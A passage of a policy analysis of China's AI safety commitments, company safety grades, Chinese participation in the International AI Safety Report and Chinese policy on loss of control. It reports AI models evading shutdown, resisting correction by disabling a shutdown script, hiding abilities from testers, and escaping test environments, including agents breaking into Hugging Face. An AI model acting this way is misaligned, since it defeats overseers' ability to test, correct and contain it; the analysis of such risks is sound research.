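CnAISDA's July 2025 version left the first five commitments unchanged, according to Concordia AI. The sixth, on frontier risk research, gained a promise to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk situations but lost a passage about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, so it now covers misuse better but loss of control less well. A seventh commitment asks companies to join international discussions and share what they learn about managing risks. The new version does not add thresholds or a promise to stop.

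Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek signed this version. AI Frontiers reported that the company was "conspicuously absent". Concordia AI said an official website listed the original 17 companies, which include DeepSeek, and five new ones: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, also appeared to count DeepSeek as a signatory of the revised text in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies.

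The website may have carried over the earlier signatures. The revised text opens in the name of CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, so it is unclear whether any company had to sign again. DeepSeek signed the December version, and none of these accounts reports that it withdrew, so its supposed absence is weak evidence that the company turned against safety promises.

#### Who checks

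No one is formally responsible for checking either set of commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models and to share some confidential details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The Chinese signatories accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text gives no stakeholder any powers.

In practice, CAICT, the think tank inside the industry ministry, is the closest thing China has to an inspector. Since April 2024, it has run a safety benchmark with the industry alliance, but companies take part voluntarily. ChinAI judged the benchmark the best of three Chinese evaluations for regular updates. In March 2025, CAICT also began collecting examples of how signatories carry out their promises. Concordia AI found the 43 summaries CAICT published too generic to give much insight into any one company.

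Chinese companies probably have more reason to take the domestic commitments seriously than the international ones. They depend on the goodwill of the ministry that backs the domestic commitments, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Signing international commitments has brought fewer obvious rewards, and the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List even though the company had signed.

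### What the companies have published

In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

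| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Published its own framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | No | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | No | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | No | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Signed | No | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Signed | Signed | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Signed | No | D− | 0.87 |
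| xAI | Signed | No | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Signed | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | No | No | F | 0.33 |

Five of the seven Seoul signatories in the index had published a framework. Z.ai and the French company Mistral had not, more than a year after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one either, but they had never promised to.

Z.ai seems to have the money for safety work. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, according to CAISI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risks, but six months later the company still got an F for existential safety. Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, it answered the institute's survey, and the reviewers found it more open than its Chinese peers. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only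 head of a graded company to endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

The grades are better evidence of what companies disclose than of how safe their models are. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor transparency, and Chinese developers may give regulators information that they do not publish. In the category that includes safety test scores, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, just below OpenAI's C and above Meta's D−. The reviewers gave the Chinese companies little credit for following government rules, and called relying on official guidance to handle existential risk "complete passivity".

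Chinese developers also publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm could match published safety results to only 31 of them. Results for nine models were available by the time of release.

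The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. It counts every release equally, although a small variant of an existing model matters less than a new flagship, and it includes models released before either set of commitments. The companies may also have tested models privately, but the signatories promised to tell the public about their models' risks, and private testing does not fulfil that promise. The nine early results are more worrying, because anyone deciding whether to download a new model needs the information at release.

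#### Retreat among the Western signatories

The Chinese text does not include a pledge to pause unilaterally if a model becomes too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, a group that includes the companies with the best grades, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to do so. Anthropic now makes a pause depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework can require it to halt development when a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability, but it also lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to rivals.

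By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on condition that companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. This is a practical argument for including Chinese developers in such commitments, since the pause cannot happen without them. The position is also convenient for the American companies, which can support a pause in principle while the condition remains unmet.

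### The Shanghai framework

The most detailed Chinese framework is the one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The laboratory is on neither list of signatories. The framework builds on the idea that safety should improve in proportion to ability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls this the "45-degree law".

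The two organisations set red lines and earlier warning signs for seven kinds of danger:

- hacking
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that proceeds without human control
- deception and scheming by a model
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework also covers how to analyse these risks, reduce them and assign responsibility for them. This makes it much closer to what the Seoul signatories promised than the Chinese industry commitments are. It names several forms of loss of control, while the industry commitments dropped their only reference to the subject around the same time.

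In the Import AI newsletter issue *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the Chinese laboratory's test results for 18 models were similar to those of Western laboratories. Clark works for a competitor of the Chinese developers, so he had little reason to flatter Chinese research. This suggests that specialists in the two countries can agree on what to test for, even though their governments share little.

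On compliance, the framework mainly shows that a lack of expertise is a poor excuse. A Chinese company that wants to publish thresholds could start from a document that a leading state-backed laboratory has already written. But the laboratory cannot make companies use it, and its tests are no substitute for a developer's own, because a developer can test a model before publishing the weights and hold it back if the results are bad.

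### Whether signing abroad predicts better practice

Comparing the two routes is difficult because every Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments also signed the Chinese ones. The only possible comparison is between companies that signed both and companies that signed only the Chinese ones. The index covers one company that signed both, Z.ai, and two that signed only the Chinese commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Z.ai scored 0.01 more than Alibaba and 0.41 more than DeepSeek. The gap between Alibaba and DeepSeek, which made the same promises, is almost as large as the gap between Z.ai and DeepSeek.

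Even Z.ai's tiny lead over Alibaba may reflect how the institute calculates the scores. Signing the Seoul commitments and answering the survey are two of the 37 indicators, so a company can gain credit for signing without changing how it builds or releases a model. Companies that are already more open may also be more willing to sign, in which case signing would not have made them more open.

The Western companies' scores cannot show whether signing improves practice, because all six in the index signed in Seoul, leaving no Western non-signatory to compare them with. Their scores range from 0.33 to 2.66, so signing does not guarantee good practice. Some American companies might also have published frameworks without the Seoul commitments, since California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to do so and the European Union has its own rules.

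SemiAnalysis's sample would allow a slightly better comparison because it includes two companies that signed both texts, five that signed only the Chinese one, and two (Moonshot AI and StepFun) that were on neither list in July 2025. But with only 31 published results across the nine companies, one unusually open developer could determine the result of the comparison. Until there is better evidence, foreign governments would learn more by asking a Chinese developer for its thresholds and test results than by asking which commitments it has signed.

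## Chinese scientists and the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned a scientific report on AI risks at Bletchley Park, and people from Chinese institutions have worked on all three editions. The latest edition still lists China among the countries that nominate advisers, but it does not list the United States. Nine of the Network's ten members are also on that list, so the report is one of the few continuing technical projects that China shares with them. Only a few people from Chinese institutions take part, though, and none of them can block or approve the text.

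### How the report works

Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and UK AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, his research institute in Montreal. According to the UK government (2025), the participating countries agreed that Britain would keep providing the secretariat until they found a long-term international home for it.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the first rules. Bengio chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers. Each government that attended the Bletchley Park summit can nominate one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as can the United Nations and the EU. The OECD later gained a nominee. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists checked early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

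If panel members disagree about the content, Bengio looks for a consensus and decides himself if he cannot find one. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. In the interim report, only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" and thought the lack of discussion of human rights assessments was a significant omission.

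No government has a veto under these rules, so the least willing one cannot weaken the text as it can at a summit. The UN's climate panel gives governments much more control because they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. But under Bengio's arrangement, governments have little reason to feel bound by findings they did not approve. The writers are also not allowed to recommend policies.

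### Who took part from China

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| China's nominee to the panel | Zeng Yi | Zeng Yi | Zeng Yi |
| Senior advisers | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Writer from a mainland organisation | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI |
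| Chinese company among the reviewers | None; companies had no part | Zhipu | None |
| United States among the nominating countries | Yes | Yes | No |

Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) and his *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also list Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as a writer. Pascale Fung of the same university was a senior adviser until she joined Meta. The opening pages of the 2026 edition name the nominating countries but not their nominees. A panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025 during work on that edition, still lists Zeng for China.

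Zeng was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences when China nominated him. The United States chose a Commerce Department official, and the United Kingdom chose a government scientific adviser. Brazil, Germany and India also nominated academics, so China's choice was not unusual. But nominating an academic makes it harder to tell whether Zeng's comments expressed his government's views or his own.

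Zeng, Yao, Zhang and Ng worked on all three versions, and no one else from a mainland institution was named as a nominee, adviser or writer in any of them. They are four of more than 100 people, a small share for the second-ranked AI power. Yao and Zhang are two of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Ng is one of more than 30 people on its writing team.

The lack of Chinese developers among the reviewers is a more serious gap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 companies that reviewed the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. None is Chinese, although the report has a section on open-weight models, which Chinese companies now lead in releasing. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the previous edition, which came out in the same month that the United States put the company on its Entity List. It is not known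 whether the secretariat stopped asking Chinese companies or they stopped answering.

### The United States drops out

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. In July 2025 the panel list still included its nominee, a commerce department lawyer, and Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), an interim supplement published that November, counted 30 countries. The edition published in February lists 29. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The commerce department did not explain why.

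The withdrawal fits the Trump administration's general dislike of international AI governance, and there is no sign that China's presence was the reason. It also had little effect on the content. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped write the report, and the leading American developers reviewed the drafts. A country's scientists can evidently stay in a project like this after their government has left. This should reassure anyone worried that Beijing might lose interest, although Chinese scientists might find it harder than American ones to continue without their government's approval.

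### What being on the list means

China nominated an adviser to the report's panel, but this does not mean it endorsed the findings. The panel gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues, and the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. China agreed to the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, but it has not agreed to the report's findings, such as those about loss of control.

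Even so, the United States' decision to withhold its name suggests that governments treat a place on the list as mild political support. China has kept its name on three versions of a text that discusses biological weapons, AI-assisted hacking and loss of human control at length. This shows at most that Beijing does not mind the association, but that is useful to know because China declined to sign the Seoul ministers' statement on similar dangers.

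The interim report records no Chinese objection, but this is weaker evidence. Zeng may have agreed with the draft, the writers may have accepted his comments, or he may have thought a public dissent was not worth the trouble. The published versions do not show who asked for which change, so outsiders cannot measure how much the Chinese participants influenced the wording.

Yao supported the interim report more explicitly, calling it a "timely and authoritative account" in a UK government press release. He spoke as a scientist who had advised on it, nine months before he helped to launch CnAISDA.

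### Influence in both directions

The report drew on Chinese research and policy through its sources as well as its contributors. The interim version cites *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan wrote with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. It also cites work by researchers at Zhipu and Tsinghua on how new abilities emerge in language models. In a note added late to the 2025 edition, Bengio used DeepSeek's R1 model as an example of progress in making it cheaper to let a model compute for longer before it answers.

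The 2026 edition also covers Chinese policy. According to *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, a China Daily article (Xu, 2026), the edition describes the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, and attributes 24.2% of the notable models of 2024 to China. Foreign officials who never read Chinese documents can therefore learn about them from a source they already use. Ng probably helped with this coverage, since Concordia AI follows Chinese AI policy closely, but the writers could have found much of the information in translation.

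Panel members are supposed to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, and some of this has happened in China. Bengio spoke at CnAISDA's plenary in Shanghai in July 2025, six months after the first full edition came out. Xu's article covered the second edition respectfully in the state press, although it was about a seminar in Washington and did not mention that the American government had withdrawn.

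The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng co-led and which was published in November, is the best evidence that Chinese experts use the report. It cites the 2026 edition in at least six footnotes, on subjects ranging from AI companions to cyberattacks, and uses the report's risk classification as one point of reference. The footnotes give the Expert Advisory Panel as the author, which makes the report sound more like a product of governments than it is.

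Staff from CAICT contributed to the conference's report, so at least some people who advise Chinese ministries have worked with Bengio's findings, though the report is not a government policy paper. The citations show that Chinese experts take the findings seriously, but not whether officials have acted on any of them.

### Other places where scientists meet

The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies, but senior researchers from China and the West do so as individuals at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in 2023. At each meeting, they spend a few days together and sign a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without permission, deceiving its makers or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

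In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton, Yao and other participants warned that some AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their developers' control. They wanted developers to demonstrate that a powerful model was safe before releasing it, and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify. They also proposed an inclusive international body, similar in purpose to the Network but with China in it, where national safety authorities would share information about risks and standardise their tests.

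The World Internet Conference cites a warning from the April 2026 London meeting that AI is reducing the expertise needed to misuse biology as it gets better at tasks such as designing pathogens.

These statements are much bolder than anything China's government has signed since Bletchley. They are also easier to agree on, because the organisers invite people who are already worried and signatories don't have to carry out the proposals.

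The Singapore Consensus is about research priorities, a subject on which rivals have less to lose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries and draws on proposals from Bengio's report, UK AISI, OpenAI and others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists at least four contributors from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, alongside staff of UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Japanese and Korean safety institutes.

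People inside and outside the Network have therefore already worked on the same technical document. They discussed which safety problems need work, though they did not test a model together or exchange anything secret. A tester in London now knows some of the people in Shanghai they would work with on a joint project.

The United Nations has the widest membership. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, to which all 193 member states were invited. The UN process suits China, which prefers to discuss AI there. It also includes the many countries that were not at Bletchley and so have no nominee on Bengio's panel.

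To avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as separate subjects. If both projects continue, the UN panel will probably have more legitimacy with developing countries, while Bengio's report will remain more useful to testers who want detail on dangerous abilities.

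#### A Chinese-led counterpart

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Its founders in 2022 included Alibaba, Tencent and two Chinese state internet bodies. It released a broader report on global AI governance at its 2025 summit in Wuzhen, according to China Daily (2025). The organisation began consulting on the frontier report in March 2026, at a symposium with more than 50 experts, some from the OECD and UNESCO.

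The roles were almost the reverse of those in Bengio's report. Chinese institutions supplied the whole writing group, and foreigners contributed or commented. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the programme with Zeng. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent all took part, so the conference had the input from Chinese developers that the 2026 edition of Bengio's report lacks. No leading American developer is on the list of contributors.

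The paper uses public information on 22 indicators to assess how well prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks. Only six of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and only seven had them for sharing information about risks across borders. The paper recommends comparable safety evaluations, ways to verify that developers keep their commitments, and joint responses to incidents. It mentions the Network's joint tests but does not object to China being outside the Network.

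They also write that humanity lacks "rigorous scientific guarantees" that superintelligence would stay controllable, and that developers should approach it cautiously until they can show that it is safe. But they rank crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems today, and describe the evidence on catastrophe as limited.

### How freely Chinese scientists can speak

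The main argument for these exchanges is that experts can meet when officials cannot. A government that talks to a rival has to consider how the meeting will look at home and whether it is conceding something. Scientists can compare evidence without committing their countries to anything, and officials can adopt useful ideas later. The record partly supports this. Chinese and Western researchers kept working together after the Network formed without China, and after the United States tightened its chip controls and withdrew from Bengio's report.

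Critics object that Chinese scientists work under state supervision, so their statements may reflect only what Beijing permits them to say. All the universities and laboratories involved depend on the state, and a professor who contradicted official policy at a foreign meeting would be taking a risk.

The objection is convincing on some subjects. In the World Internet Conference's chapter on risks, every specific real-world incident involves a foreign company or took place outside China. These include a fake video in an Irish election and models from OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of their test environments. This may be partly because American companies publish more about their failures. But with so many Chinese companies contributing, it is hard to believe that no Chinese case was worth describing. The chapter also leaves out military uses of AI, though so does the Bletchley Declaration.

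Loss of control seems to be different, because Yao's public warnings about it and the call by Zeng's team for caution about superintelligence did not repeat a standard government slogan. Chinese scientists' views on runaway AI or engineered pathogens therefore deserve about as much trust as those of other experts. Their silence about surveillance or military AI is weak evidence of what they think.

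Another limitation is that many of the same people are involved in these efforts. Bengio and Yao helped start the International Dialogues and both work on the safety report. Zeng is on Bengio's panel and leads the Beijing counterpart, to which Zhang and Xue contributed. Ó hÉigeartaigh informally reviewed the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, and the Singapore participants used the 2025 edition as a source. Agreement among these documents is therefore much weaker confirmation than agreement among the same number of independent documents would be. More participants from DeepSeek, Alibaba or the Chinese regulators would make agreement harder to reach, but any agreement would be better evidence of what China's developers and government are prepared to do.

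## Whether taking part changed Chinese policy

Supporters of including China hope that its experts take concerns about catastrophic risk home with them, and that Beijing then acts on those concerns. For this to happen, four things have to be true:

1. Experts who take part in foreign meetings gain standing in China.
2. Chinese leaders pay attention to them.
3. Official policy changes as a result.
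4. Developers build, test or release their models differently.

If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have only a 24% chance of happening. Singer and colleagues make the fullest case for this kind of influence in their Carnegie study, but they mainly defend the first two steps. In June 2025 they wrote that China's engagement abroad had not yet led to substantive safety policy at home. Chinese policy has changed considerably since then.

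### The official record

| Date | Step | Does it bind companies? | Content on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes | Yes | Not the focus |
| 2021 | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee | No | AI should always be under human control |
| July 2023 | Rules on generative AI | Yes | Not the focus |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Potential for catastrophic harm |
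| July 2024 | Party plenum decision | No, but it directs officials | Calls for AI safety oversight without naming the risks |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | No | AI that copies itself and seeks power |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | No, but it directs officials | "Unprecedented risks"; early warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | No | Preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
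| September 2025 | Emergency-response guidelines | No | Barely mentioned |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Partly; duties in general terms | "Operational loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | No, but it signals priorities | Measures against loss of control |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | No, but regulators can use it as a yardstick | Self-improving AI; models that deceive testers |

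The plenum, where Party leaders set out their plans for the next five years, was the first important step after Bletchley. Its decision placed AI oversight among public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", none of which is a catastrophic risk. A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in the People's Daily, calling for research on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

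The AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out two months later, was much more explicit. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the new principle on loss of control was about threats to human survival.

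The third and most technical edition is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities once they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that people may not be able to predict or control the results. It also calls for research into agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks.

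### Advice and obligation

China's binding AI rules barely address the catastrophic risks described in its statements. It adopted its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI before the Bletchley summit, mainly to keep control of information. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a more recent ban, which protects children from chatbots but does not address runaway AI.

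The emergency-planning documents show that policy can fall well short of what leaders call for. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The emergency guidelines that followed in September barely mention frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added no binding duties for AI developers either.

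The Framework is not binding either. Geopolitechs called the first edition a "toolbox", and the second an instruction manual with more than 30 measures for developers, providers and users. But it is advice from a Chinese regulator, and a developer that ignored it would be taking some risk. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains that officials can judge companies against the third edition.

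The May 2026 guidelines come closest to an obligation concerning loss of control. Regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The regulators were probably thinking more of agents that delete the wrong files than of agents that seek power, though the same controls could help with both.

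China may later adopt binding rules. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, described planned standards covering the whole life of an AI system but gave no timetable.

### What Xi said about loss of control

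On 17 July 2026 Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time and gave the opening speech. The published English text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), contains two passages on control. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI was advancing so fast.

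Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. He had raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* noted that state media then applied the phrase to AI.

It is less clear what Xi meant by "loss of control". Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thought Xi probably meant AI systems misbehaving, and that his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might show concern about flaws in the models. But an essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal had used a wider idea of human control, which included preserving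 human judgement. Arcesati was not convinced that Chinese leaders share the worry about misaligned AI that is common among safety researchers abroad.

Supporters of cooperation have read the speech more generously. MIRI says Xi warned that AI "could escape human control", which is stronger than what he said. The line about loss of control is half a sentence in a speech mostly about growth, open source and help for developing countries. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves the line out but keeps the passage on human control. Because the summary shortens the whole speech, the omission shows only that officials did not consider the line essential.

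Even half a sentence from Xi can matter, because ministries and companies look to his speeches for direction. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted in the same forum that leaders used to mention safety last or in passing, whereas Xi made it the second of his four main points. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers may publish.

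### From the summits to the leadership

Singer and colleagues argue that Bletchley made catastrophic risk a legitimate subject in China. This is plausible, because once a vice-minister had gone to a summit on frontier risks and China had signed its declaration, a professor who raised the subject at home could point to an official Chinese position.

But some of the experts already had standing. Gao Wen, who wrote an early paper on catastrophic risk, sits on high-level advisory bodies and had led a Politburo study session on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That session took place in 2018, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo's 2025 AI study session. Leading Chinese academics also signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023 and an open letter with Western scientists that October, both before the Bletchley summit. The summit added a government's approval to contacts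 that scientists had made on their own.

The Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025, is a useful test of whether experts in the international dialogues influenced China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, addressed the session. He was not one of the well-known scientists in those dialogues, and Concordia AI reports that he had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. That July he warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". If he told the Politburo the same thing, its members heard about loss of control from someone outside the group whose standing the summits are supposed to have raised. He may have got the idea from colleagues in that group, but nobody has shown this.

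Meetings in Shanghai that same month are better evidence of access. Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, together with Andrew Yao and two American technology executives. Hinton also told a vice-minister of science that AI must remain under human control. These meetings took place around WAIC and a scientists' dialogue, both held in China, so they support the case for inviting foreign scientists to Shanghai at least as much as the case for inviting Chinese officials to summits.

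By May 2026, AI safety had risen on the agenda of China's leaders, according to a specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* The specialist attributed this largely to advances in the technology and partly to pressure from groups inside China, and said the leaders had not yet made up their minds about AI safety.

### From attention to policy and practice

If the summits changed Chinese policy, traces of them should appear in the texts. The clearest trace is in the Chinese companies' safety commitments, parts of which repeat the Seoul commitments almost word for word. Borrowing is harder to find in the Framework. Its third edition attributes its examples of misbehaving models to industry reports, which anyone can read, so Chinese officials did not need to attend any meeting to learn about them. One example probably refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's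 agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Who drafted the framework is also slight evidence against the summits having influenced Chinese policy. China's national computer emergency team organised the work on the second edition. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the third edition's contributors included a cyberspace research academy and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, along with other institutes and companies. None of the bodies named is a founding member of CnAISDA, though some CnAISDA experts may have contributed. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that Chinese academics were debating AI governance intensely, but that much of the debate seemed to have little effect on policy.

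The evidence is weakest for the last step. No Chinese signatory had met its Seoul commitments by late 2025. Concordia AI monitors the risks of leading models and publishes reports on them. According to their titles, it found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and it reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

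Chinese developers have shown some signs of change. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's briefings covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. All three came well after the summits, as Chinese officials were growing more worried about hacking, so there is little reason to attribute them to Bletchley.

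### Other explanations

The Party's wish for political control accounts for most of the binding rules. It also affects texts that look like safety policy to foreign readers. China Media Project found that standards the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety fit the Party's system of information control. But fear of dissent does not explain why anyone would write about models that copy themselves or cheat in tests.

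DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is a good explanation for what happened that year. Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. After DeepSeek released R1, a dangerous ability might appear first in a Chinese laboratory. The Politburo held its study session three months later. However, the first Framework, which included a passage on AI seeking power, came out four months before R1. DeepSeek's success also pushed policy in the other direction, since its founder was soon meeting Xi and the leadership wanted AI adopted quickly.

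Fear of foreign hacking became important in 2026. That April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was skilled at cyberattacks. On 13 September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. The third Framework appeared the next day, with a new emphasis on automated attacks and on countries' unequal ability to defend themselves. But Mythos cannot explain the 2025 edition or Xi's remarks in January, because both came earlier. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* also reports that the spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent, had already led several Chinese agencies to issue warnings earlier in 2026.

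Chinese scientists' own work is the hardest explanation to separate from foreign influence, because many of them knew the foreign literature well. By 2023 they were publishing surveys of alignment research, the study of how to make AI follow human intentions. They also built SALAD-Bench, a test that covers whether AI models help with weapons and cyberattacks. They might have kept pressing for AI safety without any summit, but they would have had fewer official occasions for it.

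### Status and growth

Sceptics think Beijing takes part mainly to be seen as a leading power. Singer and colleagues themselves suspect this was the government's main reason for backing CnAISDA. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, sees China's tighter rules and willingness to slow model releases as part of a decade-long contest over whose AI developing countries use and who sets the global rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, rates China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as "low". Melanie Hart, an American China specialist, told Axios in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used earlier safety talks mostly to gather information.

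Taking part can influence even a government that wants status, since it may adopt a policy to earn foreigners' respect, and the policy can still work. But at least some of China's concern about AI risks is probably real. If status were the whole explanation, the strongest language should appear where foreigners will see it. Some of it does, since TC260 publishes the Framework in English as well as Chinese and Xi was speaking to visiting heads of state. However, the Politburo discussed these risks in sessions for its own members, and the guidelines on agents are for domestic developers.

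The argument that growth comes first is harder to answer. TC260's opening principles list promoting AI innovation as the first priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

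China responded coolly in September 2026 when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI development worldwide, according to the same article. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Amodei had also called for keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, so the refusal is weak evidence of how seriously China takes the risks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

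### Telling influence from coincidence

Chinese statements about AI catastrophe became more frequent after the Bletchley summit, but the timing alone cannot show that taking part caused the change. Models also became much more capable in those years, and governments everywhere had more to worry about.

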